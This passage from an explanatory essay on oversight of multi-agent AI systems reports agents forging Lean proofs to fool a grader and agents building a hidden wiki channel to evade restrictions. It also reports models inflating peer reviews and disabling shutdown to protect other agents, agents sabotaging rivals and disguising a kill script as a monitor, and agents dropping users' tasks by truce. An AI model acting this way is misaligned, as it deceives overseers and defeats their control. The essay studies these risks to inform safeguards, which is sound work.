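More agents then began to check suspicious proofs. Some demanded that the organisers revoke the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several suggested ways to repair the grader, such as searching the code for redefined symbols and checking in a separate environment that the final theorem matched the intended one. These repairs were better than adding another command to the banned list, because an agent can look for a command the list has missed.

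It is hard to tell how far the resistance spread from agent to agent. Prover-beta's messages and prover-rho's post may have recruited other objectors, or each objector may have independently found the same fakes in the library and reached the same conclusion. DeepMind could find out by replaying the run without those warnings.

Some honest agents began cheating, but the press accounts name no agent that cheated and then stopped. Prover-zeta and prover-iota came closest. According to Clark, both took part in the cheating and also sent the organisers proposals for fixing the flaw. An agent's report of a problem is therefore not good evidence that the agent isn't taking part in it.

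One objector, Prover-phi, guessed that the researchers had planted the unsolved problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web says the guess was correct, which is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that nobody had set out to test for cheating. Either way, an agent that thinks it is being watched for cheating may object more readily than one that thinks it is doing ordinary work. If many of the 24 had the same suspicion, the experiment overstates how often agents would object elsewhere.

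### Why the objections changed little

The agents believed their complaints went to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over. The agents also could not remove a fake proof from the library, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. The researchers call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents could recognise and object to cheating but could not stop it.

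A person reading the complaints might also have been too slow. Suppose prover-beta's first report had arrived ten minutes after the discovery, and someone checked for reports every 15 minutes and took five minutes to confirm the flaw. That person would have stepped in 15 to 30 minutes after the discovery. At the average pace, at least 19 of the 34 problems, and possibly all of them, would already have gone.

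The public warning seems to have come too late to save any of the problems, since Prover-rho's post stated that agents had already used the trick to solve all of them. The timing may also explain why 62 agents remained unaware despite a warning on a board that everyone could read. An agent working on a proof may not look at the board anyway, so a company that relies on warnings would need to put them where its agents can't miss them.

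A warning can also show other agents how to cheat. Prover-rho's post named the Lean feature that the cheating agents had used, so an undecided agent could have used the post as instructions. The post did no harm if no problems were left, but an earlier warning might have led more agents to cheat as well as more to object.

Boycotts were even less effective, because the cheating agents did not need the honest ones. When prover-beta stopped working, the cheating agents had one fewer competitor for the remaining problems.

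Enough of these agents objected to have been useful in a system where a single objection could stop a fake proof, as in Drexler's design. With 24 objectors among 100 agents, a randomly chosen group of ten would have about a 6% chance of including none, so most such groups would have stopped the proof. This calculation doesn't account for runs in which a shared blind spot keeps nearly all the agents quiet.

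### The same weights, different conduct

Since all 100 agents had the same weights, the weights alone can't explain why some cheated and others objected. The agents had different personas, worked on different problems, and opened the library at different times, and only some lost a problem to a cheat. Two agents in the same position might also have made different choices by chance.

One run without a comparison group can't show which of these mattered. Both The Next Web and tbreak report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so the split was probably not a fluke. But repeating a run with the same mixture of personas, problems and timing doesn't separate their effects. Restoring one agent to the moment it opened its first fake proof and running it from there a hundred times would be more informative. If it cheated in some runs and objected in others, chance played a large part.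 If it always did the same thing, something in its context determined its choice, and the researchers could change its persona or its recent losses to find out what.

The contrast with OpenAI's agents also has several possible explanations. tbreak reports that Paglieri and colleagues point out that the fraud in their experiment was visible to everyone, while in the recent incidents they cite, agents coordinated through hidden channels and there was little dissent. Another possible explanation is that most of OpenAI's agents had gone looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, whereas DeepMind's agents had all been given the library.

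Competition may also have led some agents to object. DeepMind's honest agents lost problems to the cheats, so they had a reason besides ethics to complain, and prover-beta discovered the fraud after such a loss. OpenAI's agents expected to benefit from one another's cheating. Making agents rivals might therefore help a company that wants them to report cheating, but the same rivalry led some of DeepMind's agents to cheat.

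### Open channels and graduated sanctions

Paglieri and colleagues do not think repairing the grader is enough, because they expect agents to keep finding new flaws faster than people can fix them. Their alternative draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. They treat the library as such a resource, which each fake proof pollutes for everyone. The agents would have a say in the rules and a procedure for settling disputes. Sanctions would be graduated, starting small and becoming heavier if an agent offends again.

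In the software company, a colleague might have to approve an agent's next few changes after its first offence. After a second, it might lose the right to edit shared files, and after a third, the company might shut it down. Mild first penalties matter because some accusations will be wrong, and because a harsh penalty for a small fault could make colleagues reluctant to report it.

The researchers also want developers to give agents "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels", as The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports. They argue that agents without permitted channels will build hidden ones. Clark describes a case from June 2026 that supports this. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed only to read the internet for a search task, but they found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. They left 18,000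 messages there, asking for answers, pooling results and explaining how to get around their restrictions.

One objection to open channels is that DeepMind's agents used them to cheat. Agents that had not thought of the trick learned it from the library, and private messages spread it further. Isolation would not have stopped prover-theta, which found the trick alone, but most of the other 13 would probably have stayed honest, at least for the length of the run. The Next Web is therefore only partly right that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating.

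A developer could restrict some channels and leave others open, because the channels did different jobs. The library spread the trick quickly because the system published each accepted proof immediately, without a second check. DeepMind could have held new proofs for a stricter check before sharing them, and left the board open for warnings. This would slow honest collaboration a little. It would also help only where a stricter check exists, as it does for proofs in Lean but often doesn't for a business plan or a piece of writing.

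Monitoring complaint channels matters as much as opening them to agents. The agents in this experiment had open channels, but nobody was watching for complaints, so the run can't show how well monitored channels would work. It also can't show whether sanctions would have stopped the cheating, because no agent could impose any.

### Agents that shield a colleague

Sanctions depend on agents that report honestly, but some agents may protect other agents instead. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models for this behavior. In the tests, models inflated performance reviews and took steps to save other models' weights. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent managing others may not assess them accurately if it thinks a poor review could get them shut down.

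The models differed in how openly they did this. The Jerusalem Post reports that in some trials Gemini 3 Flash routinely disabled the procedure for shutting down another agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted tasks that involved deletion and described them as harmful to a fellow agent, although it also showed some of the tendencies towards sabotage. An open refusal is much easier to deal with than an inflated review, because the person who gave the order knows that it hasn't been carried out.

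Dawn Song of Berkeley, the study's lead author, concluded that if a monitor protects its peers, "the entire oversight architecture breaks". Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) also reports that critics suspect the results may reflect the structure of the experiment more than any tendency of AI systems to cooperate. For example, a model may have inferred from the test materials that the researchers expected it to protect the other agent. The best check would be to have models write the same review during ordinary work, with no hint that another agent is under threat, and then change only what happens to an agent that gets a bad review.

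These findings appear to conflict with DeepMind's, possibly because reports had different consequences in the two studies. DeepMind's objectors wanted cheats to lose credit and had not been told that a complaint would shut another agent down, whereas the Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers made shutdown a possible result of a bad review. If agents report more honestly when the penalty is mild, that would be another reason for graduated sanctions. However, the models and tasks also differed, and it is easier to complain about a cheating rival than about a colleague that has not harmed the reviewer.

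### When the accusation is wrong

Sanctions also depend on agents accusing the right colleague. AI Village, a project in which models from different developers work together, tested whether they could do so in a game with hidden saboteurs. According to the project's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined the blank spaces in a script that GPT-5 had written and claimed to find the word "EGG" in them. All the other agents voted with DeepSeek to expel GPT-5, which was innocent.

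DeepSeek had apparently decided that GPT-5 was guilty and searched until it found something to support this. Anyone who searches enough arrangements of blank space will eventually find a short word. Requiring more votes would not have protected GPT-5, because the vote was unanimous. If the other agents had simply accepted DeepSeek's claim, their agreement added little evidence that GPT-5 was guilty.

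The DeepMind agents that objected had much better evidence. Prover-rho could show that a fake proof passed the grader, and any other agent could run the same file and get the same result. A company could require this kind of evidence before imposing a sanction, but then it couldn't sanction misconduct that leaves nothing to reproduce, such as deliberately bad advice.

Letting agents vote on sanctions also works only if most voters are honest. Among the 38 agents that knew of the trick in DeepMind's run, objectors outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14 and would have won a vote. On OpenAI's board, a vote would probably have gone against anyone who tried to stop the attack. In the mind virus experiment, some agents discussed "purging" colleagues who had not joined them, which shows how a compromised majority might use the power to sanction.

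A company could limit the damage by letting any agent freeze a disputed file but leaving penalties to a person. A false accusation would then only delay the team. A compromised agent could still freeze honest work to get its way, so the company would have to restrict how many freezes each agent can make and investigate any that prove groundless.

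## Whether sharing a model makes agents act as one

A vote among agents, or a rule that lets any one of them object, protects a company only if the agents don't all make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail together. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile defence system, all from one specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs.

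Even the worst of the students' versions failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs eight versions failed. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

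When a company runs ten copies of one language model, it is like running a single student's program ten times. Using ten models from different developers is more like using the 27 versions written by different students, so those models might also fail together more often than the company would expect.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards: Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they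 had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks.

Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. The paper estimates that when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers 5 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 points more often on Helm.

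Models sold under different brand names can also closely resemble each other. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. They compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

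similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. For questions with more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

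Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but Goel and colleagues had only a preliminary explanation for it.

Earlier studies tested models that are now old, but measurements from 2026 suggest that different models still make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

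*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when a few extreme questions were given less weight. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other models. Copies of one model gave answers that varied independently around that model's average answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03.

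Copies of a model therefore differ by chance but share the same underlying error. If a model's typical estimate is ten times too high, averaging the estimates of thirty copies removes most of the random variation, but the result is still ten times too high. Chance might lead one of the ten coding agents to switch off its tests while another hesitates, but it doesn't change the tendency they share.

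### The effective number of agents

Statisticians who design surveys have a simple way to express what correlation costs. Ten interviews on one street give less information than ten in different towns, because neighbours resemble each other. Suppose n agents each make an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

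With m independent agents it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent agents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When r is 0.5, the effective number of agents is about 1.8 for ten agents and about 2.0 for a hundred. It never exceeds 1/r, however many agents a company adds.

| Correlation between agents | Ten agents count as | A hundred count as | Upper limit |
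|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.09 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. By the formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the nine models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time.

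Some of those errors may have been reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't share. But Kohli found similar effective numbers on two other sets of sentences and on a task where judges picked the better of two answers, so the result doesn't depend on one set of ambiguous sentences.

The formula describes how much an average varies, and it can be very misleading about the chance that all the agents go wrong together. In the earlier example of a rare shared cause, the correlation was only 0.09, so the ten agents count as 5.5 independent agents. If 5.5 independent agents each joined a forbidden course with probability 0.1, all of them would join in about 1 run in 300,000, whereas the ten agents in the example all join in 1 run in 100.

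Kim and colleagues studied unanimous decisions more realistically by simulating a job market in which up to 20 firms filled the same kind of job. Each firm picked a model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, 20 firms would have left only about 0.3% of applicants without an interview (0.75²⁰). Instead, about 20% got none. Many of them were presumably poor fits for the job, so the agreement wasn't all error. Still, a company that expects at least one of 20 reviewers to disagree could be wrong far more often than if the reviewers' judgments were unrelated.

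### From shared errors to shared misconduct

A high correlation between models' answers to exam questions doesn't show that agents will all join a rogue agent. Exams give every model the same question in the same words, and models often fail together because they choose the same plausible wrong option. But coding agents that read a note about switching off the tests each have their own task and history. Whether an agent follows the note depends on what its developer trained it to refuse and on what the note offers.

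Agents that share a model could be less correlated in whether they join a compromised agent than in the errors they make, because their circumstances differ. Google DeepMind's hundred agents had the same weights, yet some cheated and others objected. They could also be more correlated in joining, because wording that persuades one copy despite its training may persuade every copy.

A developer could measure how much agents that share a model act as one by adapting the method used in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026). Five models voted on each of many software packages, and the number of yes votes had a variance 3.1 times as large as independent votes would have produced. This implies a correlation of about 0.52 between the models' votes, which makes the five models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

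To apply this to recruitment, the software company could put its ten agents beside a rogue agent in many runs, with a different message each time, and count how many joined in each run. If each agent joined independently with probability 0.1, the variance of that count would be 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. A variance of 5 at the same average joining rate would mean a correlation of about 0.5 between the agents' decisions. The message would need to change between runs because a test using only one message could find that it failed on every copy and miss another that worked on all of them.

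Some of Anthropic's experiments are closer to this situation than exams are, because the agents chose what to do. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other and picked different ones. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

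Agents can make the same choices without cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their total reward. The argument about copies that reason alike supposes that each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. If these agents had done so, they should have cooperated. In this game at least, the similarity that critics of Drexler feared did not produce collusion.

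Having the same weights doesn't make agents pool what they know either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents facts about a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also got facts of its own that favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. So if one of the ten coding agents notices another's misconduct, a company can't assume that the group will learn of it and weigh it properly.

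### Traits that pass through training

Shared weights can also let one model influence another through data that looks harmless. If a developer instructs a model to love owls and then asks it only for lists of numbers, a second model that trains on those lists may become fonder of owls, although the lists never mention animals. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the one that trains on it is called the student.

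*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the original experiments, the teacher's preference for owls passed to the student when both came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a model of the Qwen family. A likely explanation is that the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on its particular weights. A student with the same starting weights can best reproduce those numbers by changing in the same direction, which also makes it fonder of owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. Pushing a model's internal state towards a trait helped it predict the output of a teacher with that trait, most reliably when the teacher was the same model.

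Dubiński and colleagues showed that the effect extends beyond favourite animals. They altered a teacher to try to cheat in every game against a chess engine it could not beat fairly. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Students trained on lists from an unaltered teacher, or from one altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%. The cheating students trained on the printed numbers and also on the probabilities the teacher had given to other likely continuations, which gave them more information to learn from.

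A different base model weakens the effect but doesn't always prevent it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted the runs in which a student ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group:

| Teacher and student | Runs above the whole comparison group | Median gain in those runs |
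|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Other results suggest the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only when students were trained with LoRA, a method that saves computation by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model instead of changing all its weights. The effect also depended on the instructions. A student trained under one standard instruction later named wolves in 50% of answers under the same instruction but in only 13% with no instruction, close to the original 9%. Tang and colleagues dispute the LoRA finding because they saw the effect when they adjusted all the weights of a small model.

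Subliminal learning can't explain how one running agent recruits another, because it requires training and an agent's weights stay fixed while it runs. It does matter if a developer trains its next model on text written by compromised agents. Anderson warns that when a model with some exposure to an incident like July's generates training data, its traits may pass to the new model even if the developer filters the data. Every copy of the new model would then start with those traits.

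### A bias that spreads through context alone

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, found a related effect that needs no training. Language models link numbers to unrelated ideas. For example, instructing the small model Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers connected six agents running on this model in a chain and told only the first to love such a number and spread this love. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal itself.

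Afterwards they asked each agent for its favourite animal. With the most effective number, the second agent named the lion about 25 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers, and the last agent named it about 6 times as often. The bias therefore passed through agents whose own instructions never mentioned the number, but it usually weakened as it passed from agent to agent. The last agent showed a clear effect for only three of the ten animals.

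A filter would find nothing harmful in a message praising 613, and rewording the message might not help if it kept the number. But changing an agent's favourite animal is far from making it misbehave. In a test closer to misconduct, three agents in a chain discussed numbers chosen to make the model more or less truthful, then answered questions about common misconceptions. The third agent scored 73.3% after the worst number and 74.6% after the best. The model scored 78.7% without the conversation, so discussing numbers at all lowered the score more than the choice of number did. An explicit instruction to misbehave reduced the score to 63.4%.

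The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaces "viral misalignment" in the earlier title with "spreading subliminal biases", which better describes effects this small. The links, such as the one between 613 and lions, are also specific to each model. In a mixed team, every agent might come to favor 613, but only those running the original model would connect it with lions.

### The same weights with opposed goals

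Agents that share a model don't necessarily act as one. When Anthropic gave incompatible translation tasks to three agents running on the same model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. This happened on every model Anthropic tested.

Some of the sabotage was deliberately deceptive. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its version of the program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised a script that killed competing processes as a system health monitor. The shared weights may explain why the agents made the same hostile assumption and used similar methods, but their goals came from their instructions. A compromised agent therefore can't rely on a copy of itself to support an aim that conflicts with the copy's task.

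Anthropic ran each model 120 times, and about 118 of the Mythos 5 runs (98%) ended in a truce. A run counted as a truce only if all the agents agreed to the settlement. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The 98% describes only how the runs ended, and some Mythos 5 agents first locked the others out and later restored their access.

In many of the truces, agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a person to step in. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead settled the dispute themselves with a contest over which programming language produced the fastest program. In one contest, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

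A company would usually prefer a truce to sabotage, but agents would also need the ability to drop their orders by agreement with their peers in order to collude. Giving agents opposed tasks may therefore be less effective at preventing collusion when the agents are more capable, as Yudkowsky argued against Drexler, although the agents in these truces did not plan together against people. Anthropic used three copies of one model in every run, so the experiment can't show whether copies make peace more easily than different models would.

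### What mixing model families buys and costs

Using models from several families helps most against faults specific to one set of weights, such as the link between 613 and lions. It helps much less against mistakes that most models make, which is why Kohli's seven model families counted as little more than two independent judges.

To choose independent judges, it is better to measure their correlation than to go by who developed them. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula, the least correlated pair counts as 1.7 independent judges and the most correlated as 1.2. A company could therefore get most of the benefit of all nine judges from two weakly correlated ones.

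A poorly chosen reviewer may be too lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without a key, and every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. A judge can't spot an error that it would make itself, so a reviewer from another company will also miss any error it shares with the model under review.

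How a company combines the reviewers' answers also matters. On the questions about Colombian law, the best of 15 models was right 90.5% of the time, but a majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so majority voting discarded many correct answers. A rule that lets one reviewer pause the work would make better use of those answers, because a person could check whether the lone objector was right, but it would also cause more false alarms.

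A mixed team may also be less capable. In two of Kohli's three sets of sentences, the best judge alone beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. If stronger models make more similar mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found, a company that wants a different kind of reviewer may have to accept a weaker one, which could be easier to deceive.

Mixing models also gives an attacker more kinds of agent to try. Suppose a malicious message has a 10% chance of working on any given model, and if it works on a model, it works on every copy. If the ten coding agents run on one model, the message recruits all ten in 10% of cases and none in the rest. If they run on five models, two copies of each, and the models respond independently, it recruits at least one pair in 41% of cases, but all ten in only 1 case in 100,000.

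Whether the company should use one model or several depends on what a single recruited agent can do. If any of the ten coding agents could publish harmful code alone, the company should probably run them all on the model that best resists recruitment messages, because each additional model gives the attacker another chance to succeed. If ten reviewers must all approve the code before its release, the company gains by running them on different models, because the attacker then has to get past every model.

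Real models don't respond independently, so mixing models among the reviewers will help less than this example suggests. In the memory experiments, a harmful note often worked at least as well on a different model as on a copy of the model that wrote it. Before relying on a mixed group of reviewers, the company should test them on examples of the misconduct it fears and count how often they all miss the same one.
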